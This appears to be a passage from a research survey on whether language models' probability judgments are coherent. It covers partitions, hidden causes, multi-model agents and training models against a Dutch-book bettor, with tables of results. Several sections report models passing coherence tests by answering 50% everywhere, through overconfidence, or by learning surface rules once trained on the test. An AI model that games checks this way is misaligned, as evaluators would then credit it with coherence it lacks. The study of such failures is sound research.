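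To test whether adding up block-group estimates helped only by averaging out noise, Shah and colleagues asked about some of the whole tracts twelve times each. GPT-6.1 Sol's typical error was a factor of about 1.20 whether they averaged three answers or twelve. Adding up the block-group estimates, which took about as many calls as the twelve answers, cut it to 1.14. Multiplying the number of block groups by an average size did worse than both methods, so the individual block-group estimates must contain useful information.

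Listing a tract and its block groups in one prompt made the answers add up, but mostly because the models chose a total and divided it. Their block-group estimates also became less accurate.

### Hidden causes

The cases can also be causes that a model has to infer from evidence. *Latent Coherence* tests these because of Scientist AI, a system proposed by the AI safety organization LawZero that would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It could answer a question directly, or list possible hidden explanations, estimate the probability of each and average over them. LawZero's training method penalizes inconsistent probabilities, so in a well-trained system both routes should give the same answer. *Latent Coherence* measures how closely the two answers agree in ordinary models without such training.

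Suppose a machine has one of three faults, and a model reads the inspection log and assigns the faults probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It puts the machine's chance of failing a test at 0.9 with the first fault, 0.4 with the second and 0.1 with the third. These answers imply a probability of 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.59 that the machine fails the test. If the model answers 0.50 when asked for that probability directly, the gap is 9 percentage points, or 0.36 in log-odds.

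Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, each in a separate session. The evidence included track records of news sources, inspection logs, tables of counts, and claims about invented people and places. Every question had a calculable correct answer. Some items had three wordings of every question. For these, let r̄ be the average gap over the three wordings and σ² the variance of the rewording noise. Subtracting σ²/3 from r̄² removes the part that noise alone would produce. The persistent gap in the table is the square root of the average remainder.

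| Model | Mean gap (log-odds) | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap gives extra weight to large errors, so it can exceed the mean gap. It was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Gemini and GLM had the same mean gap, but GLM's gap varied mostly with the wording, so averaging answers over several wordings should reduce it more than Gemini's. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence.

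Every model's mean gap was at most 0.055 on track records, inspection logs and tables of counts that gave all the numbers. The largest gaps came from verbal evidence about claims with several linked parts, where Gemini's mean gap was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. Six of the seven models had mean gaps of only 0.04 to 0.11 on inspection logs described in words, so a lack of numbers was not the main difficulty. DeepSeek's persistent gap was larger where the evidence stated every probability.

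The results here don't support always breaking a question into cases to avoid the macro fallacy. When Gemini's two answers were far apart, the one built from the cases was closer to the truth 64% of the time. But for Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answer had the smaller average error.

### Broad and narrow labels

Sorting a message into categories gives another partition. A bank's software might sort a request directly into one of 150 types, or first choose a broad subject and then a type within it. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) compared the two routes in Jev, a commercial classifier, and Laya, a model that runs locally. Both systems return a probability for every option.

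The 2,500 inputs came from three public collections: factual questions, customer requests and commands to a voice assistant. For each input, Joy asked for the broad category, the narrow label directly, and the narrow label assuming each broad category in turn. This took 72,000 questions across both systems.

The probability of a broad category should equal the total probability of its narrow labels. Making the two agree would require moving an average of 22% to 35% of Jev's probability between broad categories, depending on the collection, and 42% to 69% of Laya's. The disagreement about narrow labels must be at least as large, because adding up the differences within a category can cancel some of them but can't increase their total size.

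On the customer requests, going through the broad categories lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. Jev's accuracy also fell and Laya's also rose on the other two collections. Higher accuracy didn't always mean better calibrated probabilities. On the voice commands, Laya's accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.046 to 0.124.

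Some of Laya's incoherence may come from a software setting that sharpens the probabilities when there are more than ten options and flattens them when there are five or fewer. Laya can then give inconsistent answers to two questions about the same message even if the model's underlying scores are consistent.

### Four specialists and a total of 2.50

Some AI agents split a question among several models, or among several calls to one model. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) studies what happens when the agent combines the answers. In one example, the question is which kind of US AI startup will have the largest stock-market launch in 2026: infrastructure, model lab, applications or other. Four models each received one outcome as a yes-or-no question, without seeing the other three. They gave probabilities of 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.50 rather than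 1.

Each answer is coherent by itself, because any single number between 0 and 1 is. But a bettor who sells the agent a bet on each outcome collects 2.50 and pays out 1, a sure gain of 0.375 per unit staked.

Kotawala measures the failure by the ordinary distance from the assembled answers to the coherent polytope. For m outcomes of which exactly one will happen, the nearest coherent list subtracts the same amount from every answer, as long as none of them falls below zero. The distance is then

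$$d=\frac{|\text{total}-1|}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here it is about 1.50/2, or 0.749 before rounding the answers.

### When coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole

Suppose an agent assigns each of its questions to one of k components and uses that component's answer. Let Mₐ be the coherent polytope for component a's questions alone, and M\* the coherent polytope for all the questions. The product M₁ × … × Mₖ contains every list of answers in which each component's part is coherent. It contains M\* because each part of a coherent list is coherent.

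**Theorem.** Coherent parts guarantee a coherent whole if and only if M\* = M₁ × … × Mₖ.

If the two regions are equal, any list with coherent parts lies in the product and therefore in M\*. If they aren't equal, the product contains some list r outside M\*. When each component gives its own part of r, every part is coherent, but the agent's combined list is r, which is incoherent.

When the regions are equal, repairing each part separately also gives the best repair of the whole. The squared distance between two lists is the sum of the squared distances between their parts, so one can minimize each part's distance independently.

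The theorem does little more than spell out what a guarantee means, and Kotawala describes the mathematics behind it as classical. It becomes more useful when we ask when the regions are equal, which is exactly when any possible pattern of answers to one component's questions can occur with any possible patterns for the others. Multiplying the components' joint distributions then gives a joint distribution for everything. If logic rules out some combination, that combination is still a list of 0s and 1s in the product, but it can't belong to M\*, because a list of 0s and 1s is never a weighted average of other such lists.

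So a single logical link between components removes the guarantee. If one component gives the Republican a 0.6 chance of winning an election and another gives the Democrat 0.6, the agent is incoherent even though each component is coherent, because the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 1.2.

This condition is stricter than Vorob'ev's, which assumes that the tables agree on the questions they share. The Monday–Tuesday and Tuesday–Wednesday rain tables, for example, fit together if they agree about Tuesday, but nothing ensures that they agree if they come from separate components. Kotawala treats the need to agree on a shared question as another link between components, so even this short chain fails the product condition. The guarantee holds only if the components share no questions and there are no logical links between their questions.

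Averaging avoids the problem when every model answers every question. If each model's list is coherent, so is the average of the lists, because the polytope contains every weighted average of its points. But asking four models every question takes four times as many calls as dividing the questions among them, and agents usually divide the work to save calls.

### 1,876 assembled forecasts

Kotawala tested this on groups of related questions from Paleka and colleagues and on events from the prediction market Polymarket. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B) answered every question. Kotawala repaired each model's answers so that they were coherent across each group, then assigned each question to a random model and kept only that model's answer. Any incoherence in the result therefore came from mixing the models.

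As a control, Kotawala repeated the experiment with four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of the four models. The last two columns compare the average distances on a subset of the cases.

| Relation | Cases | Incoherent | Distance, four models | Distance, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition | 268 | 94% | 0.098 | 0.058 |
| Negation | 536 | 66% | 0.114 | 0.025 |
| Or | 536 | 43% | 0.072 | 0.040 |
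| And | 536 | 33% | 0.054 | 0.019 |

The mean distance across all 268 partition cases was 0.118. For a partition with four outcomes, this means the probabilities add up to about 24 percentage points more or less than 100%.

The ranking depends partly on how strict each relation is, since "and" and "or" allow a range of answers. Chance also matters, because with two questions and four models, both questions go to the same model a quarter of the time, and that model's repaired answers can't conflict. So only about 75% of the negation cases could have failed, and 66% did.

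Between 22% and 60% of the distance remained when one model supplied all the answers. Differences between models therefore cause much of the incoherence, but separate runs of a single model also disagree. Kotawala repeated the one-model test with the model's randomness set to zero. The distance for negation rose from 0.025 to 0.096, which Kotawala takes as evidence against sampling noise. This is puzzling because four identical runs would have a distance of zero once their answers were repaired, so the runs must still have differed for some other reason. Better evidence against noise comes from a test with three models, in which raising the number of samples per question from 8 to 32 left the average distance for negation at 0.143.

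The distance can be predicted from how much the models disagree, before anyone assembles their answers. In a partition, each model's repaired answers add up to 1, so the average answers of the four models do too. Let Vⱼ be the variance of the models' answers for outcome j. The random assignments are independent, so the variances add up, and the total of the assembled answers misses 1 by a mean square of ΣVⱼ. The formula for d then gives

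$$\text{average of } d^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}V_j .$$

The prediction for the partition cases was 0.0137, and the observed value was 0.0146. Similar formulas came within 6% for negation and "or", but predicted too much incoherence for "and".

Kotawala also ran the partition cases on a stronger panel (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick). Slightly more of the cases were incoherent than before, at 97.8%, but the mean distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072. The percentage is not very informative here because it counts even tiny mismatches, and answers from different models will almost never add up to exactly 1. The stronger models' answers were closer together, and only 43% of the cases had a distance above 0.05.

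### Asking the models to fix it

An obvious remedy is to give the models more information. Kotawala tried three ways of doing this on partitions where each model had seen only its own outcome, as in the example with four specialists. The table compares these methods with projection onto the coherent polytope.

| Remedy | Partitions | Mean distance before | Mean distance after | Still above 0.05 |
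|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search results for each model | 30 | 0.260 | 0.283 | 87% |
| Telling each model about the partition | 30 | 0.260 | 0.066 | 53% |
| Another model reconciles the answers | 100 | 0.214 | 0.028 | 15% |
| Projection | 100 | 0.214 | 0 | 0% |

It isn't surprising that searching didn't help, because facts about one outcome don't include the answers given for the others. The prompt and the reconciling model each removed most of the incoherence, but the prompt made 5 of 30 partitions worse and the reconciling model made 7 of 100 worse. Most of the partitions that got worse were already nearly coherent.

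In another experiment, on 20 partitions, each model saw all the outcomes, the rule that the probabilities must add up to 1, and the other models' first answers. The mean distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but no partition became fully coherent. One likely reason is that all the models revised at once, each responding to answers that the others were about to change.

A coordinating model can solve this if it can query the specialists repeatedly. Kotawala gave a strong reasoning model tools for consulting them and submitting a final list, and all 200 of its submissions were coherent. It needed about 6.7 calls per outcome, while projection takes one call per outcome and about a millisecond of calculation. The comparison gives projection an advantage because it receives the rule about the total as an input, whereas the prompted models have to work out how to use it.

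### Repairing the assembled answers

For the four specialists, projection subtracts 0.375 from each answer and gives 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335. By the projection theorem, this improves the Brier score whichever kind of company wins. Here the improvement is 0.375², or about 0.14, for every outcome.

The repaired list is coherent, but it may not be a good forecast. Claude Haiku 4.5's answer, the lowest at 0.39, drops to almost zero, yet it may have been the lowest only because the other three models exaggerated more. Projection doesn't identify which specialist caused the excess, so it subtracts the same amount from each answer.

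On questions with known outcomes, repairing the assembled answers improved the average Brier score by 0.0137 for negation, 0.0076 for "and" and 0.0048 for partitions. The gains are small partly because the experiment had already repaired each model's own answers, which improved the partition scores by 0.030. For the stronger panel, the gain on partitions was 0.012. Kotawala compares this with 0.018 for the weaker panel, but that figure doesn't match the 0.0048 above, so it is unclear which panel benefited more.

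The average score for "or" got worse by 0.0027. By the projection theorem, this cannot happen if every recorded outcome is logically possible, so some must be impossible, such as a yes for A and a no for "A or B". Kotawala gives the same explanation.

How much someone gains from repaired forecasts depends on how they use them. On 1,252 bets with exactly one winning outcome, a bettor who spread money in proportion to the repaired probabilities would have ended each bet with about 18% more, as a geometric average, than one who used the unrepaired ones. Under two betting rules that make their own corrections to the probabilities, the advantage was only 0.6% and could have been due to chance.

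Most of the evidence comes from simulations that assigned questions to models at random. Real agents choose their specialists, which may make their answers more coherent. When a planning model assigned the questions and wrote instructions for each specialist, the mean distance on 20 partitions was 0.113, compared with 0.231 for random assignment, though all 20 were still incoherent. Kotawala also supplied every logical link by hand. An agent that passes its results along in prose may never state that four questions cover all the outcomes of one event, and nobody can compute the distance until someone works that out.

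### Failures that a total would catch

Adding up the probabilities of all the outcomes is a complete test for a partition, because any probabilities that add up to 1 are coherent, so it would have caught every incoherent partition in both panels. In some cases a much smaller test would have been enough. Any two of the four specialists' answers add up to more than 1, so a tester who knew that only one kind of company could win would have needed only two answers to find the incoherence.

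Totals below 1 are harder to detect, as with the ten candidates at 9% each. Kotawala doesn't report how many partitions had totals below 1, but there were probably many in the main experiment, since random assignment gives a total of exactly 1 on average. The other three relations involve only two or three questions each, so a small test already covers the whole set.

Checking that the cases' probabilities add up to 1 would have caught almost none of the failures with hidden causes or labels, because the probabilities that models gave to the possible causes nearly always did, and Joy rescaled the probabilities in each set of labels so that they did. A tester has to compare the direct answer with the one calculated from the cases. For the machine with three possible faults, this takes seven answers, and leaving one out can hide the error. Without the 0.9 for the first fault, the other answers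 imply only that the machine's chance of failing is between 0.14 and 0.64, so the direct answer of 0.50 appears consistent.

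## Whether training on small tests produces wider coherence

A developer who can measure a model's incoherence can also train the model to reduce it. Small tests are practical for this because training needs many quick scores, and testing a whole set of judgments at once can be slow. But passing small tests doesn't guarantee wider coherence. Suppose a model is certain that mountain A is higher than B and that B is higher than C, but also certain that A isn't higher than C. The model passes every test that checks only two of these claims, although the three together are contradictory. If training on small tests does produce wider coherence, the reason must be how models learn.

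### Models trained on their own texts

In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) trained 60 small models from scratch on an artificial language in which every sentence states which of two objects comes first. For each collection of training texts, they simulated fifteen authors who each had consistent beliefs but disagreed about parts of the order. To measure a model's belief in a sentence, they hid the word for "before" or "after" and recorded the probability the model gave to the missing word.

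After this first training, the probabilities of opposite sentences added up to about 1, but the models often broke Bayes' rule. Each model then wrote new texts from its strongest beliefs and trained on them for 300 steps. Violations of the rule fell, even though nobody had trained the models to follow it. Betz and Richardson conclude that many local corrections gradually make the whole belief system more coherent. However, they tested only two or three sentences at a time, sometimes after a short context, so their evidence is much stronger for the local corrections than for coherence across the whole belief system.

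The researchers also tested transitivity, by requiring P(a before c) to be at least P(a before b) × P(b before c). Some models broke this rule in more than 15% of cases before self-training, and fewer models did so afterwards. But coherent beliefs can break it too. Suppose a model gives the orders abc, bca and cab a probability of 1/3 each. Then "a before b" and "b before c" each have probability 2/3, while "a before c" has probability 1/3, which is less than 4/9. A model could reduce these violations by settling on one order, without becoming more coherent.

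If the model adopts the majority view on each sentence, the same three orders produce a real contradiction, in which a comes before b, b before c, and c before a. *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium* attributes the inconsistency of such models to this voting paradox, because they treat each sentence separately and follow the share of authors who support it.

Betz and Richardson then taught the models a statement that contradicted the authors' shared assumptions. Models that kept training on their own texts learned it with little loss of coherence, while those that trained on the new statement alone became much less coherent.

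### A ladder of bettors

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Daniel Dragonevskiy trained language models directly against a bettor. Andrews had suggested using the arbitrage profit this way but had not tried it. The bettor has one unit to stake and can bet on at most k related claims. The bettor's largest sure gain is the arbitrage profit of the most incoherent group of that size. No such bettor can therefore make a sure gain against a model exactly when the model passes all the small tests of size k. As k increases, the tests cover larger groups of claims, until a single test covers the whole set.

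In practice, Dragonevskiy includes only groups connected by a listed rule, such as a claim and its negation or the three comparisons in a transitive chain. The paper compares the ladder to the Sherali–Adams hierarchy, but the ladder's steps are weaker because, with separate bettors, the tables for different groups don't have to agree.

Dragonevskiy predicts that a model trained at size k will become more coherent on new examples of relations up to that size, but not on relations of size k + 1. The theorem doesn't imply this, because it shows only that a model can pass at one size and fail at the next, as in the mountain example, and not what a model will learn. The NP-hardness of the whole-set test doesn't support the prediction either, because it concerns large sets and doesn't imply that three claims are harder to learn than two.

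### Small errors within a format, large ones between formats

Before any training, Dragonevskiy checked whether the models were incoherent enough for the problem to be worth fixing. The plan, written in advance, was to abandon the project if the median sure gain was below 0.05 for every model. The main test covered negation, rewording, conjunction and transitivity, using claims about real and invented things. The questions were yes-or-no in Russian, true-or-false in English and numbered choices in Russian. Each probability came from the model's prediction of the first word of its answer.

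All four models fell below the threshold. Dragonevskiy accepted that result for the planned measure, then looked for incoherence that the median did not show. The last two columns compare the probability of the same claim in the yes-or-no and true-or-false formats.

| Model | Median gain in the planned test | Mean gain between formats | Claims with a gain above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
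| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

The gain per unit staked is half the difference between the two probabilities, so the smallest model's answers differed by more than 50 percentage points for a quarter of the claims. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. But on negations and rewordings of claims about mountain heights and river lengths, its median gains were 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5.

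Some of the gap between formats could come from errors in reading the answers. In an early run that Dragonevskiy discarded, one answer option began with the same letter as the Russian word for "true", which reversed the results. Answers to the numbered choices were largely unrelated to those in the other formats, so the comparison excludes them. The two remaining formats also differ in language, so it is hard to say how much a change of format alone would matter.

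### Why next-word training could cause this

Dragonevskiy argues that a model can be incoherent across formats because it predicts text well. Suppose half the writers of the training texts assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it write formally 70% of the time, and those who deny it, 30% of the time. A perfect predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.70 in a formal context and 0.30 in an informal one. A bettor can buy a bet on the claim at 0.30 and sell it at 0.70, for a sure gain of 0.40, or 0.20 per unit staked.

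A larger model or more text of the same kind wouldn't close this gap, because both predictions are already correct. The model's probabilities are coherent within each style, since a mixture of coherent authors' probabilities is coherent. Next-word training never compares the model's answers about one claim in two contexts, so it does nothing to make them agree.

One objection is that the model is being rational, because style is evidence about who wrote the text. Dragonevskiy agrees, but replies that a user switching from Russian to English provides no evidence about the height of a mountain. This is a good reply, and it explains why perfect text prediction isn't enough to make a reliable forecaster. But it may not explain the measured gaps, because most of the models had further training to follow instructions, and Dragonevskiy noticed the pattern only after the planned test had found little.

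### Training against the bettor

The first training experiment used the smallest Qwen model. One version learned only to answer factual questions. The other also received a penalty equal to the bettor's gain on two kinds of pairs:

$$\frac{|P(A)+P(\text{not }A)-1|}{2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|P_1(A)-P_2(A)|}{2},$$

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in the two formats. The table shows averages over four runs of each version, tested on claims that weren't in the training data. The penalty didn't cover transitivity or conjunction, which involve three claims.

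| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median gain | 0.237 | 0.331 | 0.003 |
| Between formats, mean gain | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.043 |
| Transitivity, mean gain | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| Conjunction, mean gain | 0.070 | 0.118 | 0.069 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 86.2% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.4% |

Negation incoherence almost disappeared. Dragonevskiy reports that any change in conjunction was within noise, as the ladder predicts, and that transitivity improved, contrary to the prediction. The averages don't support such different conclusions about the two. Training on facts alone made both worse, and the penalty kept both close to where they had started. On this evidence, training on pairs of claims protected coherence among three claims but didn't clearly improve it.

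The damage from training on facts alone fits other evidence. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly and found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI took the same position every time on 71% to 94% of them. Models given narrow further training, such as on insecure code, contradicted themselves much more. The two most incoherent had also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so a general loss of ability may explain part of the difference.

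### Collapse into empty coherence

Half of the runs with the penalty collapsed. A model can reduce both penalties to zero by answering 50% to everything, and some did roughly that. Others became certain of claims that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. In the collapsed runs, accuracy on chains of comparisons fell to chance. One run that didn't collapse reached 97.5% accuracy on the same chains, with almost no negation incoherence.

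*Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) describes a similar problem. If training penalizes a model only for breaking the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", the model can satisfy the rule by denying that a daffodil is a flower. The paper's remedy was to add known facts to the training.

Dragonevskiy used much the same remedy in a second experiment. For claims whose truth was known, a calibration term added a penalty of half the squared difference between the model's probability and the claim's truth value (0 or 1), so an answer of 50% received a penalty of 0.125. Claims about invented things had no such term, because 50% is a reasonable answer to them.

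Eight of this experiment's ten runs of the main version met the planned standard for stability. The next table also includes a later version with the calibration term but no betting penalty, which separates the effects of the two.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and calibration | Facts, calibration and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, median gain | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
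| Between formats, mean gain | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity, mean gain | 0.0036 | 0.020 | not reported | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | not reported | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains | 73.0% | 94.0% | not reported | 91.4% |

The calibration term alone cut negation incoherence by more than half, as expected, since it pulls the probability of a true claim towards 1 and that of its negation towards 0. Adding the betting penalty reduced the remainder about eightyfold. The calibration term didn't reduce incoherence between formats, so the improvement there came from the penalty.

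It is less clear what prevented collapse. In the second experiment, Dragonevskiy also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions. This alone could have kept some runs from ending with a collapsed model.

With both terms, transitivity was better than before any training. This is the best evidence that coherence can spread from pairs to groups of three, but the improvement is tiny. The average gain fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, a change of 0.2 percentage points in the largest correction needed. A model can also pass a transitivity test by hedging, since answering 50% for all three comparisons is coherent. Dragonevskiy gives no conjunction figure for this experiment, and none of the tests involved more than three claims.

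The accuracy figures are more encouraging, because they show that a model can become more coherent without getting worse at its task. In *From Drift to Coherence*, which studies a simpler kind of consistency, training also made a model's repeated answers to a multiple-choice question more stable without reducing accuracy.

### Larger models and a bettor that learns

The results carried over only partly to the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Negation incoherence fell from 0.118 to zero, and the mean gain between formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of the planned halving. But in one of four runs, accuracy on facts collapsed to 51.3%. In a small follow-up, Dragonevskiy tried a weaker penalty and a stronger calibration term, with two runs of each, and none of the four collapsed. Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, improved on both measures and also became more accurate.

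In these experiments, the program already had the logical relations between claims. To test whether a bettor could find such relations itself, Dragonevskiy trained a small network to divide its stake among four real bets and four decoys, such as a claim paired with the negation of an unrelated one. The network received only prices and surface features, like shared words. It learned to put about 75% of its stake on the real bets, up from about half, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as before. This could help with ordinary text, where nobody has listed the logical relations, but the network was still choosing among pairs.

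### Certainty that passes for coherence

The near-zero medians of the larger Qwen models in the first measurement were partly a product of overconfidence. A model that is certain of every claim passes the tests for rewording, conjunction and transitivity. Dragonevskiy later measured how far each answer was from 50%, on a scale from 0 for an even chance to 1 for certainty. The 7-billion-parameter model was close to 1 almost everywhere. The least confident tenth of its answers began at between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of question, and 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 95% or 5%.

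Such certainty can't be justified for claims about invented things. SmolLM3, by contrast, was much more confident about real things than invented ones, so this kind of overconfidence isn't an unavoidable result of size.

Models can also avoid contradictions by rarely giving definite answers. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan asked four small models whether statements followed from given premises or contradicted them. One Qwen model almost never contradicted itself, but gave a definite answer in only 7.4% of cases. TinyLlama gave one in 79.4% of cases and broke the negation rule every time. A test of coherence alone would rank the Qwen model higher, although that model would be of little use. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives a simpler example. On questions with three possible labels, a system that always answers 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for "the label is not X" satisfies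 every rule, but its answers give no information about which label is correct.

### Calibrated answers can contradict each other

Even if a calibration term prevents collapse, calibration training alone does not guarantee coherence. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Each answer can have this kind of record over many cases without the answers fitting together in each case, as coherence requires.

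*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* has an example that can be adapted to the weather. Suppose it rains on half of all days. When asked whether it will rain, a forecaster always knows and answers 0% or 100%. When asked whether it will stay dry, the same forecaster always answers 50%. Both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated, and their averages add up to 100%, as coherence requires, but on every day the two probabilities add up to either 50% or 150%.

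*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) tests for this kind of failure with a benchmark called CoherenceBench, or C1. One test compares a model's confidence on a two-step question with its confidence on the second step alone. For instance, a model might be asked where a film's director was born, then asked again after being told who the director was. Matta and colleagues sampled sixteen answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the model's confidence. In 31% of cases, the model they studied most closely was less confident on the second step alone, which should be easier. When they asked the model to state its confidence, the rate was only 4.9%, mainly because its stated confidence was nearly always close to certainty.

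The 31% figure probably overstates the incoherence. A model may wrongly attribute the film to a famous person whose birthplace it can state correctly. If the prompt then identifies the director as someone obscure, the model should become less confident about where the director was born. With sixteen samples, chance can also reverse a close comparison.

Matta and colleagues conclude that the usual ways of improving calibration leave logical violations unchanged, but their results are mixed. Telling one model to reason step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its product-rule errors by 41%, but hardly changed its sensitivity to rewording. In another comparison, training on human feedback slightly improved calibration but made product-rule errors 15% worse. Chandak and colleagues' forecasting model also changed unevenly after training for accuracy. Its violations of the Consequence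 check fell by 67%, but its negation errors rose.

This unevenness makes sense if training grades each answer separately. A perfect forecaster that used all its information every time would be coherent, but a model that falls short can improve its answer to one question without changing its answer to a related one.

*Rethinking LLM Confidence* tests the alternative of penalizing contradictions directly. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, trains a model to avoid Dutch books built from four templates, each a pattern of logically related questions. This produced more coherent answers than training on the Brier score, both on questions like those in training and on questions outside the training distribution. The result supports training directly against contradictions and agrees with what Dragonevskiy found between formats. But training on the Brier score may do little for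 coherence, so it may be a weak baseline. Questions outside the training distribution also don't necessarily involve larger groups of related questions. A model could apply the four learned patterns to any subject and still give ten candidates 9% each.

### Training on the test

A test provides weaker evidence about a model's beliefs once the model has trained on it. Before training, if the probabilities the model gives a claim and its negation sum to 1, that is some evidence that both answers reflect one underlying judgment. After training, the model may only have learned to subtract one answer from 1 when a question contains certain words.

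Suppose 90% of models with a settled judgment pass a negation test, and only 10% of models without one do. If a tester initially gives a model a 50% chance of having a settled judgment, a pass raises that chance to 90%. If training lifts the two pass rates to 99% and 90%, a pass raises that chance from 50% to only 52%.

Dragonevskiy found signs that the training carried over partly to a new wording. The trained Phi model had seen negations of the form "it is not the case that". With the new wording, "it is false that", its median sure gain was 0.0052. That was far below the 0.126 of the version without the penalty, but still several hundred times the 0.0000076 it had with the familiar wording.

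Testers can keep their tests partly useful by leaving individual facts, whole relations and larger groups of questions out of training. If a model trained on pairs also did well on rings of five questions, a rule about the word "not" couldn't explain that result.

Developers can also repair a model's forecasts afterwards without changing the model, as Yuan and colleagues do with a second model that reads the forecaster's reasoning. Researchers can't learn much about the forecaster's own coherence from the repaired forecasts, but they can still measure it from the original answers.
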